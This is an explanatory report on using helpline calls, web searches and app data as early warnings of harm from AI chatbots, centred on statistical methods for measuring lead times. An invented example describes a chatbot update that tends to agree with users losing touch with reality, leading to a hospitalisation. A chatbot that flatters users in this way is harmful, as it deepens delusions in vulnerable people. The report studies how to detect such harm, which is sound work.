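# Helpline calls, search queries and app signals as early indicators of harm from AI chatbots

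## Early signals, formal reports and two kinds of lead time

Syndromic surveillance means watching a population for early signs of illness instead of waiting for confirmed diagnoses. Health agencies count actions people take when they first feel unwell, such as ringing an advice line or buying medicine, and look for unusual rises. The UK Health Security Agency (UKHSA) runs several such systems in England. The *Syndromic surveillance* page on its public dashboard gives the aim as "an early warning of health threats".

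Someone who catches COVID-19 and develops a cough might search the web for the symptoms that evening, then contact NHS 111, England's phone and online service for non-emergency health advice, a day or two later. Most people recover at home, but a few get worse and go into hospital, perhaps a week or more after that first search. A single search can't predict an admission, but across a whole city, searches and calls may start to climb well before admissions do, which gives hospitals some time to prepare. Mellor, Overton and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding the leading indicators of hospital admissions from COVID-19 across successive waves*, found that searches and calls started to climb 5 to 20 days before admissions in most parts of England.

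People harmed by AI chatbots (conversational programs such as ChatGPT) may leave similar traces. They or their relatives may call a crisis line or search for help online, and their use of the app may change. A formal incident report, meaning a record in a public database, a notice required by law, an official complaint or a court filing, may follow much later or not at all. The methods that worked for hospital admissions might therefore reveal rising harm from chatbots before formal reports do, although a signal that precedes the report can still come after the harm.

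### Indicators, outcomes and the delays between them

An indicator series is a count over time of something that may give early warning of harm, such as daily calls to an advice line. An outcome series is a count over time of the harm itself, such as hospital admissions or recorded AI harms. The same institution can supply both. *Framework for Evaluating Public Health Surveillance Systems for Early Detection of Outbreaks*, written by Buehler, Hopkins and colleagues for the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, gives the example of a laboratory. Its confirmed results are ordinary disease reports, while the number of tests doctors order from it is an indicator, because doctors order more tests when they begin to suspect something.

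Real indicator series are noisy. According to UKHSA's *Remote Health Advice Syndromic Surveillance System Bulletin (England) 2025 Week 48* (2025), NHS 111 handled 50,510 triaged calls on Wednesday 26 November 2025 and 78,903 that Saturday, an increase of more than half, presumably mostly because GP surgeries close at weekends. UKHSA therefore smooths its counts with seven-day averages and, where it has enough history, compares them with a baseline, the level it would expect for the time of year. A count can rise while staying below its baseline, as calls about acute respiratory infections did that week. UKHSA also warns against using the data to estimate how many people have an illness. The calls show changes in how many people seek advice, which depends on more than whether they are ill.

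Even so, such a series can show an outbreak early. Cooper, Smith and colleagues (2008), in *Tracking the spatial diffusion of influenza and norovirus using telehealth data*, studied calls to NHS Direct, an earlier national advice line, during the winter of 2005–2006. Calls about fever in school-age children rose in Central England in January, two weeks before GPs' diagnoses of flu-like illness there rose above their baseline. Both series were weekly counts, so the gap probably has more to do with when families called than with how quickly the figures were published.

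Data latency, the delay between an event and the moment an analyst can see it in the data, also matters. Buehler and colleagues break the path from illness to warning into steps. A person develops symptoms and acts on them, an organisation records the action, processes the record and passes it on, and the health agency then sorts and analyses it. Latency builds up in every step after the person acts. For the hospital study, Mellor and colleagues could get Google search data with no delay and NHS 111 data a day late, but figures from the NHS COVID-19 app came out only once a week. They left out any source that took more than a week to reach them, however well it might have tracked the epidemic.

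The delay also depends on who has access to the data. UKHSA's *Syndromic surveillance summary* (2026) for Monday 31 August to Sunday 6 September is dated Thursday 10 September. A member of the public relying on it would learn of Sunday's calls four days late and Monday's calls ten days late, although the agency's own analysts see daily figures. An outside researcher studying chatbot harm could easily face the same kind of delay in seeing a helpline's or a company's records.

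A rise in any of these series is hard to interpret without knowing exposure, which here means how much people use an AI system, and so how many chances there are for harm. If the number of people using a chatbot doubles and the number calling a crisis line about it also doubles, the chatbot has not become more dangerous per user, though the total harm may well have doubled.

Abraham, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens*, list three things that can raise a count of AI incidents: more harm per unit of use, more use, and a greater readiness to notice and report harm. They could separate the first two for self-driving cars because California requires companies testing the cars to disclose the miles driven. Between December 2020 and November 2024, the number of incidents stayed about flat, while the number per million miles fell, though not by enough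 to rule out chance. The researchers know of no comparable figures for other kinds of AI. For chatbots, an analyst would have to rely on something like published user numbers, which give little information about how long people talk to the system or what they discuss.

If more people use a chatbot, both the calls that mention it and the recorded harms may increase. The two series will then look related even if the calls provide no advance information about harm.

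### Three dates

Three dates are enough to describe how early a signal is:

- *s* is the date on which the signal becomes usable
- *h* is the date of the harm
- *r* is the date of the formal report

A signal is "usable" only when the data have arrived and the rise is clear enough for someone to act on. Issues in Science and Technology's *Syndromic Surveillance*, an assessment from the early years of these systems, notes that health departments typically wait a day or two after an alarm to see whether the numbers stay high. Even if each of about 3,000 US counties ran one system that gave a false alarm only once in a thousand days, the country would have about three false alarms a day. Waiting for more data reduces false alarms but makes *s* later.

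The two kinds of lead time are then simple subtractions:

lead over harm = *h* − *s*

lead over reporting = *r* − *s*

A positive number means that the signal came first. The two are linked, because the lead over reporting equals the lead over harm plus the time the report took:

*r* − *s* = (*h* − *s*) + (*r* − *h*)

For hospital admissions, the reporting delay is very short. During the period that Mellor and colleagues studied, each hospital trust (a local group of hospitals) submitted its figures by 11 am for the previous 24 hours. The official count came at most about a day after the harm, so there was no need to specify whether a signal had preceded the harm or the count. The distinction matters for AI incidents, because Abraham and colleagues put the lag between an event and its report at anywhere from days to months.

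An example with invented dates shows how much difference this makes. In the first column, a wave of respiratory illness is about to reach a city's hospitals. In the second, a company has updated its chatbot, and the new version tends to agree with users who are losing touch with reality.

| | Respiratory wave | Chatbot update |
|---|---|---|
| Calls begin to rise | 2 January | 5 March |
| Signal usable (*s*) | 3 January | 24 March |
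| Harm (*h*) | 13 January | 10 March |
| Formal report (*r*) | 14 January | 8 September |
| Lead over harm (*h* − *s*) | 10 days | −14 days |
| Lead over reporting (*r* − *s*) | 11 days | 168 days |

In the chatbot case, worried relatives start calling a crisis line on 5 March, and one user is hospitalised with severe delusions on 10 March. The helpline needs time to code its call notes, so an analyst doesn't see the rise in calls until 24 March. That is two weeks too late to warn of the first harm, but still 24 weeks before the first formal report, a lawsuit the user's family files on 8 September.

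The calls began five days before the hospital admission, but the 19-day data latency turned that five-day lead over harm into a 14-day lag. The same latency shortened the lead over reporting by only about a tenth, from 187 days to 168.

Something similar happened with an ordinary disease in 1993, when a parasite in Milwaukee's water supply made more than 400,000 people ill. According to Issues in Science and Technology, it emerged afterwards that sales of diarrhoea remedies had more than tripled weeks before health officials knew of the outbreak. The buyers were presumably already ill, so the sales could not have warned of the harm to them in advance. But officials could have learned of the outbreak weeks earlier if anyone had been monitoring the sales.

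The value of a signal that arrives after the harm depends on whether more harm is coming. The same assessment contrasts two imaginary attacks. In one, 90 people breathe in anthrax at once, and a warning can only speed up their treatment. In the other, 24 people catch smallpox and infect 72 more, who fall ill about ten days later, and a warning that comes too late for the first group could still protect the second. A faulty chatbot that stays online is more like the smallpox case, although the harm need not spread from person to person. If another user in the invented example goes into hospital on 20 April, the signal of 24 March comes 27 days before that harm. If the company had withdrawn the update by the middle of March, the signal would mostly be useful for finding people who need help and working out what went wrong.

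A long lead over reporting, though, is weak evidence on its own that a signal is good, because almost any signal looks early next to a report that takes six months. In the example, nearly all of the lead comes from the slowness of the lawsuit and hardly any from the quality of the helpline data.

### Mental-health crises and scams

It is useful to compare two kinds of harm. The first is mental-health crises linked to chatbot use, including suicidal crises and AI-associated delusions (false fixed beliefs that arise or worsen during chatbot use, which the press often calls "AI psychosis"). The second is scams that reach people through chatbots or are carried out with a chatbot's help, for instance when a fraudster uses one to write convincing messages. People describe both kinds online. In *Move Fast and Mend Things*, Rowe, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) collected 575,000 Reddit posts about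 AI harms from January 2025 to June 2026. The categories they drew from the posts include severe mental-health crises, financial fraud and impersonation. They suggest that such posts could provide early-warning signals, but treat them as noisy traces of harm rather than a direct measure of it.

In mental-health crises, even *h* is hard to determine. *Engagement-Optimized Care* (2026) argues that harm often starts building before anything that looks like a crisis, as a user comes to rely on the chatbot, habitually confides in it and drifts away from other support. The harm could be dated from the first delusional belief, the first missed day of work or the hospital admission, and the choice might change the lead over harm by months. The evidence so far is coarse. *Delusions and Harms Associated with AI Chatbot Use* (2026), an analysis of 185 reports, places the onset of psychological harm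 mostly in the second and third quarters of 2025, but its raters agreed only moderately on whether a given report described delusions. For a study of lead times, the practical choice is probably to use a dated event, such as an emergency visit, and acknowledge that the harm started earlier.

The formal record also has a problem with dates. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) describes a search for US cases of chatbots and self-harm in a monitor of AI incidents in the news, run by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD). The search found 8 matches for 2024 and 77 for 2025. Harm may well have grown, but many of the matches were reports of lawsuits or general accounts of how chatbots respond to talk of suicide. A lawsuit over an old death adds to the count for the year of the news story, so a series like this mixes up *h* and *r*.

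Losses from scams are easier to date, because the bank records the day money leaves the account. But the victim may not realise for some time that they have been defrauded, and may never learn whether the fraudster used a chatbot.

The hospital researchers measured leads with cross-correlation, which shifts one series in time to see where it best matches another, and with Granger causality, which tests whether one series' past values help to predict another. No published study appears to apply either test to early signals of harm from AI chatbots. In the nearest precedent, which concerns self-driving cars, Abraham and colleagues ran a lagged cross-correlation between incidents in a database built largely from news reports and the collisions that companies must report to California's Department of Motor Vehicles. The best match came when the database trailed the official reports by two months,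 but the correlation was only 0.199, and no shift of up to six months either way gave a statistically significant result. Both series recorded incidents, so the study did not test early warning. But if news-based records follow real collisions this loosely, a helpline series could track chatbot harm quite well and still show no clear lead over the incidents in a public database.

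## How cross-correlation and Granger causality measure a lead

If calls to an advice line rise ten days before hospital admissions do, comparing each day's calls with the same day's admissions will make the two look only loosely related, because admissions are still climbing when calls peak and calls are already falling when admissions peak. Cross-correlation avoids this by shifting one series by different numbers of days and comparing the two at each shift. Granger causality is a stricter test, because an indicator passes only if its past values improve on a prediction made from the outcome's own past. Both methods can find leads that don't exist, and most of the work in using them is ruling those out.

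### Cross-correlation

Let *x* be the indicator, *y* the outcome and *k* the number of days between them. The cross-correlation at shift *k* is

r(k) = Σ (xₜ − x̄)(yₜ₊ₖ − ȳ) ÷ √[ Σ (xₜ − x̄)² × Σ (yₜ − ȳ)² ]

where x̄ and ȳ are the averages of the two series. The top line takes each day's calls, measured from their average, multiplies them by the admissions *k* days later, also measured from their average, and adds up the products. If busy days for calls line up with busy days for admissions *k* days later, the sum is large and positive. The bottom line rescales it, so that the result lies between −1 and 1.

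Here is a small invented example, with eight days of data:

| Day | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calls (*x*) | 2 | 4 | 8 | 6 | 3 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Admissions (*y*) | 2 | 2 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 6 | 3 | 2 |

Admissions follow exactly the same pattern as calls, two days later. Both series average 3.625, and the squared distances from the average add up to 35.875 for each, so the denominator is also 35.875. With no shift, the products in the numerator add up to −7.125, and the correlation is about −0.20. Someone comparing the two series day by day would conclude that they were barely related.

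With a shift of two days, day 1 of calls pairs with day 3 of admissions, day 2 with day 4, and so on, which leaves six pairs. Their products add up to 30.594, and the correlation is about 0.85. The other shifts give lower figures:

| Shift in days (*k*) | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-correlation | −0.20 | 0.45 | 0.85 | 0.31 | −0.36 |

The correlation at a shift of two days is below 1, even though one series is an exact copy of the other, because two days at each end have no match. These days add nothing to the numerator but still count in the denominator. Some papers, such as *Evaluation of Directed Causality Measures and Lag Estimations in Multivariate Time-Series*, correct for this by averaging over the remaining pairs. In this example the correction would give 1.14, which is above the maximum possible correlation, because the unpaired days happen to be quiet. The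 correction makes little difference with a year of daily data and a two-day shift, but it can matter when the series is short and the shift is long.

Papers also differ in the sign they give the shift. In *COVID-19 in Switzerland real-time epidemiological analyses powered by EpiGraphHub*, which compares case counts between Swiss cantons, a positive shift means that the first series leads the second, as it does in this report. Other papers write the same lead as a negative number.

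### Reading the lead from the peak

Researchers usually take the shift with the highest correlation as the lead time. In the hospital study, Mellor and colleagues call this the "optimal lead time". In the example, it is clearly two days, because the correlation peaks sharply there.

Real peaks are often much flatter. *Multi-source COVID-19 surveillance in Fujian, China* compares the share of COVID-19 tests that came back positive at a set of monitoring hospitals with the share in the wider population. The correlation was highest, at 0.931, when the hospital figures led by a week, but it was 0.925 with no shift. A few unusual weeks could easily have reversed the order, so the position of the peak alone is weak evidence of a one-week lead. The researchers treated the two series as moving together.

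A peak at the edge of the search window is just as unreliable. Suppose an analyst tries shifts of up to 30 days and finds a correlation of 0.60 at 28 days, 0.62 at 29 and 0.64 at 30. The optimal lead comes out as 30 days only because the search stopped there. Extending the search may make the estimate worse, because epidemics come in waves and a long enough shift will match one wave of calls with the next wave of admissions. Mellor and colleagues limited their search to 30 days in either direction for this reason, and they warn that a maximum at 30 days may mean that the signal is poor or that the two series are out of phase.

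The height of the peak matters as well as its position. A lead of 25 days is of little use if the correlation at that lead is 0.1. If the peak is broad, an indicator that correlates best at three days may still correlate highly at 14 days, so it could help a hospital planning two weeks ahead. The researchers therefore looked separately at the correlation at exactly 14 days, which health officials had told them was a meaningful amount of time to act.

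Mellor, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Recommendations for the analysis of leading indicators in epidemic surveillance*, note that most studies still give a lead time as a single number. They recommend giving a range, found by repeating the calculation for different places and periods, or on many randomly resampled versions of the data. They also recommend splitting a long study into shorter periods, because if the lead is five days in one wave and fifteen in the next, analysing both together may give an average that is wrong for each.

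Dynamic time warping lets the lead grow or shrink over the course of an epidemic instead of assuming it is fixed. It matches each day in one series with one or more days in the other, never going backwards in time, and picks the matches that minimize the total difference between paired values. In the example above, it could pair the calls of day 3 with the admissions of day 5, since both are 8, and the two-day gap would be the lead at that point. But the method will find some alignment between any two series, related or not, so Mellor and colleagues had to restrict it. They rescaled the series to comparable sizes, allowed no match more than 35 days apart, limited how steeply the alignment could stretch, and left the ends free so that the first and last days didn't bunch together. They also chose a matching rule that allowed for a leading alignment. A lead found this way is better as a check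 on the other two methods than as evidence by itself.

### Granger causality

Calls can have a high cross-correlation with later admissions and still be useless for predicting them. Admissions change fairly slowly, so the best guide to tomorrow's figure is usually today's. If calls rise and fall with admissions, they will also correlate well with tomorrow's admissions, but they won't improve the forecast at a hospital that already has its own admission figures.

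The Granger test compares two regressions (equations that predict one quantity from others). The first predicts today's outcome from its own recent past, here the previous three days:

yₜ = a + b₁yₜ₋₁ + b₂yₜ₋₂ + b₃yₜ₋₃ + error

The second adds the recent past of the indicator:

yₜ = a + b₁yₜ₋₁ + b₂yₜ₋₂ + b₃yₜ₋₃ + c₁xₜ₋₁ + c₂xₜ₋₂ + c₃xₜ₋₃ + error

The analyst fits both to the same data, so the values of *a* and the *b*s may differ between them. The null hypothesis, the assumption that the test tries to reject, is that the indicator adds nothing:

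c₁ = c₂ = c₃ = 0

The second regression will always fit at least as well as the first, because it has more numbers to adjust. The question is whether it fits better by more than luck would explain. To measure the fit, the analyst squares each day's prediction error and adds up the squares, which gives the residual sum of squares (RSS). The F statistic then compares the improvement per added term with the error that remains:

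F = [ (RSS without indicator − RSS with indicator) ÷ m ] ÷ [ RSS with indicator ÷ (n − p) ]

Here *m* is the number of indicator terms, *n* the number of usable observations and *p* the number of coefficients in the larger regression.

Suppose there are 100 usable observations and three lags, and the residual sum of squares is 120 without the indicator and 100 with it. The larger regression has seven coefficients (one constant, three for the outcome's past and three for the indicator's), which leaves 100 − 7 = 93. Then

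F = (20 ÷ 3) ÷ (100 ÷ 93) ≈ 6.2

If the indicator added nothing, F would exceed about 2.7 only 5% of the time. A value of 6.2 or more would occur less than 0.1% of the time, so the analyst rejects the null hypothesis and says that calls "Granger-cause" admissions.

The term "Granger causality" is unfortunate here, because calls to an advice line don't put people in hospital. Infection causes both the calls and the admissions, and the calls come first. That is enough for early warning, but where the mechanism is less obvious, readers could wrongly conclude that the earlier signal causes the later one.

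Passing the test is also weak evidence that an indicator is useful. In the example, the typical error falls by only about 9%, because it shrinks with the square root of the residual sum of squares. Much smaller improvements pass when there is more data. With 1,000 observations, a fall in the residual sum of squares from 120 to 119 would be enough.

The number of lags also affects what the test can show. In the hospital study, Mellor and colleagues used lags of one, two and three days, because the test loses power as the number of lags grows. This test can show that recent calls help to predict admissions, but not whether the lead is four days or fourteen, so they reran it with admissions 14 days later as the outcome. If the test includes too few lags of the outcome, it may also attribute to the indicator a pattern that earlier values of the outcome would have explained.

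Widely spaced data can hide a lead. If calls lead admissions by two days but an analyst has only weekly totals, most of the rise in both will fall in the same week, and last week's calls may add very little to a forecast of this week's admissions. *Detectability of Granger causality for subsampled continuous-time neurophysiological processes* (2016) examines the same problem in recordings of brain activity and discusses a version of the test that also counts links within the same period. That version can still detect a link in widely spaced data, but it generally can't distinguish a lead from a same-period link, so it doesn't reliably show which series came first. Estimating daily figures by drawing a line between weekly ones doesn't solve the problem, because the estimates for the days between two Sundays depend on the second Sunday's figure, which wasn't available during the week.

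### Shared trends and seasons

Both methods work best on stationary series, which fluctuate around a steady level in much the same way throughout. Two series that both grow, or that both peak every winter, will correlate whether or not they are connected. Hitchcock's *STAT 520* lecture slides on forecasting use the example of monthly milk and electricity production in the United States from 1994 to 2005. Both rose over the period and varied with the seasons, and their cross-correlation was significant at many different shifts. Growth in chatbot use could make helpline calls and recorded harms correlate in the same way.

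Two unrelated series can correlate strongly even without sharing a steady trend. A random walk is a series in which each value is the previous one plus a random step, like the running total of a gambler's wins and losses. Xie and Zhu (2026), in *Nonsense rank correlations between independent random walks*, study pairs of unrelated walks. The ordinary correlation between two such walks doesn't settle to zero as the series get longer. Its variance stays at about 0.241, a standard deviation of about 0.49, so a correlation of 0.5 is not unusual.

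Rank correlations, which use only the order of the values, have the same problem. For unrelated random walks, Xie and Zhu calculate a standard deviation of about 0.47 for Spearman's rho and 0.33 for Kendall's tau, the two most common kinds. With 2,000 observations, the usual 5% test treats any tau beyond 0.029 in either direction as significant. Most pairs of unrelated walks will exceed that threshold, and a false finding becomes more likely as the series gets longer.

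The standard remedy is differencing, which replaces each value with its change from the previous one. This turns a random walk back into its separate random steps. To remove a seasonal pattern, the analyst can subtract the value for the same month a year earlier, or for the same weekday a week earlier. After taking both kinds of difference and applying a further step called prewhitening, Hitchcock found that milk and electricity were basically uncorrelated.

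Differencing removes slow build-ups along with trends and makes day-to-day noise more prominent. A harm that grew by 1% a week for a year would be hard to see in the weekly changes. In the 2026 recommendations, Mellor and colleagues simulate an epidemic in which the indicator clearly leads on the original scale. The lead is less pronounced once they convert both series to growth rates. They advise choosing the conversion based on knowledge of the process, instead of trying several and keeping the one that gives the best lead.

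### Autocorrelation and prewhitening

Removing trends and seasons is usually not enough to prevent a false lead. Most series of this kind are autocorrelated, so if calls are unusually high today, they will probably be high tomorrow too. A hundred days of such data contain much less information than a hundred independent measurements, because a single chance rise can last for a week or two. If two unrelated series each have a few such rises, some time shift will probably line them up.

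Software commonly draws a band around zero and treats any correlation outside it as significant. As *Time Series Regression with Correlated Errors* points out, the usual band assumes independent observations, and it should also widen at long shifts, where fewer pairs remain. For 100 independent observations, the band runs from about −0.20 to 0.20. With only six pairs, as in the worked example, it would run from −0.80 to 0.80, and a correlation of 0.85 would be only just outside it even though one series is a copy of the other.

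*Vector Time Series and Spurious Correlation* gives a formula for the effect of autocorrelation. If two series are unrelated, the variance of their sample cross-correlation is approximately

(1 ÷ n) × [ 1 + 2 Σ ρₖ(X) ρₖ(Y) ]

where ρₖ(X) is the correlation of the first series with itself *k* days earlier, ρₖ(Y) is the same for the second, and the sum runs over all *k* from 1 upwards. Suppose that both series have a correlation of 0.9 from one day to the next, falling to 0.81 after two days, 0.73 after three, and so on. The bracket then comes to about 9.5, and the band for 100 observations should run from −0.60 to 0.60, three times as wide as the software's default. A correlation of 0.4 would look highly significant in the default plot and mean very little.

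If either series had no autocorrelation, every product in the sum would be zero and the ordinary band would be correct. Prewhitening tries to remove the autocorrelation from one of the series. *Temporal correlation between malaria and rainfall in Sri Lanka* describes the simple version. The analyst first fits a model that predicts rainfall from its own past, and keeps only the errors, the part of the rainfall that its past did not predict. The analyst then applies the same model, with the same coefficients, to the malaria counts, keeps those errors too, and calculates the cross-correlation between the two sets. In the case above, the analyst would subtract 0.9 times yesterday's value from today's in both series. Applying the same filter to both preserves the delay between them.

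Prewhitening can change the correlations drastically. *Temporal correlation analysis between malaria and meteorological factors in Motuo County, Tibet* reports correlations of up to 0.5 between malaria and temperature a month earlier. After prewhitening, the plots of correlation against time shift looked entirely different.

The simple version of prewhitening suits cases where influence runs only one way, as from rainfall to malaria. Helpline calls are a less clear case, because news of harm might prompt people to call. Prewhitening also depends on choosing the right model, and it tests whether the parts of two series that the model doesn't predict rise together, rather than whether the series themselves do. *Effective degrees of freedom of the Pearson's correlation coefficient under autocorrelation*, a brain-imaging paper, raises both of these last objections and recommends leaving the data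 unchanged and correcting the margin of error instead. It acknowledges, though, that prewhitening is usually recommended for finding a lead.

The Granger test is partly protected because both regressions include the outcome's own past values. This protection works only if the lags capture that past properly, and it fails against trends, unmodelled seasonal patterns and smoothing.

### Smoothing with later values

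Suppose that calls and admissions both jump on the same Thursday, so neither leads. An analyst who finds the calls too noisy replaces each day's call count with a seven-day average centred on that day. Monday's average covers the previous Friday to Thursday, so it includes the jump, and the smoothed calls start to rise three days before the actual calls did. A Granger test on these figures could easily find that calls predict admissions, and collecting more data would not correct the mistake.

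*Why You Should Never Use the Hodrick-Prescott Filter* (Hamilton, 2016) shows that filtering can make series appear to predict each other. Economists often use this filter to separate a series into a smooth trend and a remaining cycle. It calculates the trend at every date from the whole series, past and future. Hamilton applied it to quarterly American stock prices and consumer spending from 1950 to 2016. When he used quarter-to-quarter changes instead, past values told him little about either series. Spending did not predict stock prices at all, and stock prices perhaps predicted spending modestly. After filtering, each series became highly predictable from its own past and the other's, which Hamilton attributes to the filter rather than the data.

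The hospital study may have this problem. Mellor and colleagues smoothed all their indicators with LOESS, a method that ordinarily fits a curve to the days on both sides of each date. Some of the lead they measured may therefore come from the smoothing, and they acknowledge that their smoothing choices would substantially affect the results.

A one-sided filter uses only the current and earlier values, so an analyst could have calculated its output at the time. The simplest kind is a seven-day average of today and the previous six days. It adds an average delay of about three days, so smoothing only the outcome would create a false lead for the indicator. In the 2026 recommendations, Mellor and colleagues advise treating both series with the same method, preferably with the same settings, and also reporting results for the unsmoothed data.

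*Detectability of Granger causality* repeats an earlier result that, in theory, the one-step Granger test gives the same answer before and after almost any one-sided filter that can be reversed to recover the original data. A plain seven-day average doesn't quite meet this condition, because it removes the weekly cycle, which can't then be recovered. A filtered series may also need many more lags to describe it than the original did. Hamilton adds that a one-sided Hodrick-Prescott filter would no longer artificially predict the future, but would still create patterns that are absent from the original series.

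Hamilton recommends instead regressing each value on values from about two years earlier and treating the error as the cycle. Moura (2024), in *Why You Should Never Use the Hodrick-Prescott Filter. A Comment on Hamilton*, replies that this method gives very similar results to the Hodrick-Prescott filter in Hamilton's own example, and that it introduces a mechanical lag. Even if both objections are right, it is still unsafe to test for a lead on figures that contain later data.

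### Many tests at once

An analyst who runs 20 independent tests at the 5% level on useless indicators has a 64% chance of finding at least one that appears to work. Analysts can easily run far more than 20, because searching for the best shift between 30 days earlier and 30 days later involves 61 correlations for each indicator, although neighbouring shifts tend to produce similar results.

Two corrections for multiple tests are common. The Bonferroni correction divides the threshold by the number of tests, so 20 tests at an overall level of 5% would each need a p-value below 0.0025. A p-value is the probability of a result at least this strong if there were no real lead. Controlling the false discovery rate is less strict. It limits the expected share of false leads among the results that pass, so more real leads get through, along with a few false ones.

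An Italian study of helpline calls shows why these precautions are needed. Del Casale, Pileri and colleagues (*Facing the Shadow Pandemic*, 2023) compared daily calls to Italy's national anti-violence number for women in 2021 with nine measures of the COVID-19 epidemic, including cases, deaths, tests and hospital admissions. They expected the epidemic to drive the calls, since women who feared another lockdown with a violent partner might seek help. They ran Granger tests in both directions, with lags of up to four days, and treated p-values up to 0.1 as "a strong hint" of causality.

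Three of the nine measures Granger-caused calls to the domestic violence line, but calls Granger-caused eight of the nine, including COVID-19 cases and deaths. Taken at face value, this means calls helped predict later cases and deaths. The researchers suggest that COVID-19 might cause aggressive behaviour before the infection is diagnosed.

Chance may be a simpler explanation for many of these results. The researchers applied a Bonferroni correction to their correlations but not to the Granger tests. Nine measures in two directions make 18 tests, so the corrected 5% threshold would be about 0.003. The three results in the expected direction are all well above that, and two of them, with p-values of 0.087 and 0.089, would fail even the uncorrected 5% threshold. The p-values for cases (0.004) and deaths (0.013) are also above the corrected threshold. Only the results for hospital admissions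 and the number of tests carried out are clearly below it.

The result for swab tests is a clue to what may have gone wrong. It has the highest test statistic, but it's hard to see why calls about violence should predict how many swabs Italy takes. Testing drops at weekends, and calls probably vary with the day of the week too. The model's four lags don't include the same day of the previous week, so the calls may have improved its predictions only because they indicated the day of the week. The published methods mention neither differencing nor any adjustment for the day of the week.

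Calls also rose by about 18% a day between 16 and 24 November, just before the International Day for the Elimination of Violence against Women. The researchers suggest that publicity for the day explains the peak. Infections in Italy were rising again at the time and kept rising into the winter, so the publicity may have helped make the calls look like an early sign of the epidemic.

The correlations are also weak evidence. They are Kendall's taus, and none in the main table exceeds 0.16, which is about half the standard deviation that Xie and Zhu calculate for unrelated random walks. This comparison is probably too strict because calls, unlike random walks, tend to return to a normal level, but an ordinary significance test is too lenient.

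The printed figures also need checking. For deaths, a second version of the Granger test gives a p-value of 0.121, almost certainly a misprint for 0.012. The test statistic beside it is 12.84, and in the same table a statistic of 12.74 has a p-value of 0.012. As printed, the p-value suggests that the second test did not confirm the first. The F statistic of 0.38 for deaths must also be wrong, because a value that low could not produce a p-value of 0.013.

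Ondrikova, Harris and colleagues (2023) took many more precautions in *Predicting Norovirus in England Using Existing and Emerging Syndromic Data*. They tested whether NHS 111 calls, GP visits, Google searches and Wikipedia page views could predict laboratory reports of norovirus, a common stomach infection. They used weekly data from July 2015 to the end of 2019, removed trends and seasonal patterns, differenced every series, and ran Granger tests with five weekly lags for six age groups and nine regions. They started with 163 possible indicators and dropped those that correlated only weakly with the reports, which left between 25 and 65 for nearly every group.

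That still means between 350 and 900 pairs of series. At the 5% level, 18 to 45 of them would have passed by chance in each direction. After correction for the false discovery rate, most indicators showed no significant relationship. Eleven, including calls about vomiting in young children and searches for "stomach bug", predicted norovirus reports in at least one group.

Norovirus reports, in turn, predicted 18 of the indicators, including searches for "how long does norovirus last". Such searches follow the outbreak, as one would expect if they come from people who are already ill or whose families are. An analyst who tested only whether the indicators predicted reports would have missed this.

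In two cases the prediction ran both ways: between views of Wikipedia's *Gastroenteritis* page and reports from the South East, and between vomiting calls for adults aged 25 to 44 and reports for children under five. Parents and small children infect each other, so the second result may reflect real feedback. Both series may instead reflect the same unobserved wave of infection, each containing information about it that the other lacks. The Granger test can't distinguish between these explanations. A series that predicts the outcome may still be useful when the outcome also predicts it, but two-way prediction is no evidence that the series consistently comes first.

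Some of the one-way results are also odd. GP visits for vomiting in children under five predicted norovirus only among people aged 45 to 64. Toddlers may infect their grandparents, but they would surely infect their parents too. As a check, the researchers used a random forest, a machine-learning method that combines many decision trees. It confirmed some leads, such as vomiting calls about under-fives as a predictor of norovirus in that age group. But it ranked searches for "stomach bug" as unimportant for the same children. The most important predictor was searches for "norovirus 2016", which had followed the outbreaks in the Granger test and, because the term includes a year, are unlikely to be much help the following winter.

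### Forecasts on unseen data

The most convincing check is to forecast later data that the model has never seen. The Granger test, as researchers usually run it, measures how well a regression fits the data used to build it, and an indicator is much less likely to pass a forecasting test by chance. In the 2026 recommendations, Mellor and colleagues distinguish an association lead, where two series line up in hindsight, from a predictive lead, where the indicator improves forecasts on unseen data. An operational lead is a predictive lead that remains after allowing for data latency and the other delays of real use. Cross-correlation can establish only an association lead.

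McDonald, Bien and colleagues (2021), in *Can auxiliary indicators improve COVID-19 forecasting and hotspot prediction?*, ran this kind of check for 306 US hospital regions. Their basic model predicted COVID-19 case rates 7 to 21 days ahead from the current rate and the rates one and two weeks earlier. They then added one indicator at a time, such as insurance claims for doctor visits, survey answers or Google searches about loss of smell or taste. Every day from June to December 2020, they refitted the models on the previous three weeks of data and made new forecasts.

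The indicators improved the forecasts only modestly. The best models scored 20% better than a forecast that cases would stay where they were, and the advantage shrank to about 10% at three weeks. The basic model, which used no indicator, achieved much of that advantage. To check that the indicators' gains were real, the researchers replaced each indicator with random noise resampled from its own history, and the gains almost disappeared.

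The gains were largest when cases were flat or falling. When cases were rising, which is when people most want a warning, several indicators made the forecasts worse. Only the Google searches helped on average during those periods. A single correlation for the whole period would not have shown this difference.

For each forecast, McDonald and colleagues also used the figures available on the forecast date, except for the Google series, for which they had no complete record of earlier versions. This matters because insurance claims keep arriving for weeks, so the figure for a given day changes long after it is first published. When they repeated the work with the final, corrected figures, the results looked up to 10% better than was possible at the time. The ranking of the indicators also changed. Two indicators drawn from similar insurance claims performed almost equally well on the final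 data, but one was clearly better on the data available at the time because its early figures needed less revision. A helpline that codes its call notes weeks late would need to keep dated copies of its counts for anyone to run the same check.

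## What the tests found for hospital admissions in England

England stopped offering free COVID-19 tests to everyone on 1 April 2022. Hospitals had relied on case counts to anticipate waves and now needed another early signal. Mellor and colleagues, most of them at UKHSA, compared COVID-19 admissions at 121 hospital trusts with five possible early signals: Google searches, NHS 111 calls and online enquiries, the NHS COVID-19 app, rapid home tests, and ZOE, an app in which volunteers logged their symptoms each day. The data ran from 1 October 2021 to 29 August 2022 and covered three Omicron waves (BA.1, BA.2 and BA.4/5).

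Searches and NHS 111 contacts consistently led admissions by 5 to 20 days, while the two apps and the rapid tests ranged from 7 days behind to 7 days ahead. But the leads varied between waves and between hospitals. By the winter of 2024–25, UKHSA's forecasts of COVID-19 admissions used neither searches nor NHS 111 data.

### How the researchers set up the study

Patients counted as admissions if they tested positive for the virus on arrival or, if they were already in hospital, within the past 24 hours. The count therefore included people with the virus who came in for another reason, such as a broken leg, and people who caught it on the ward.

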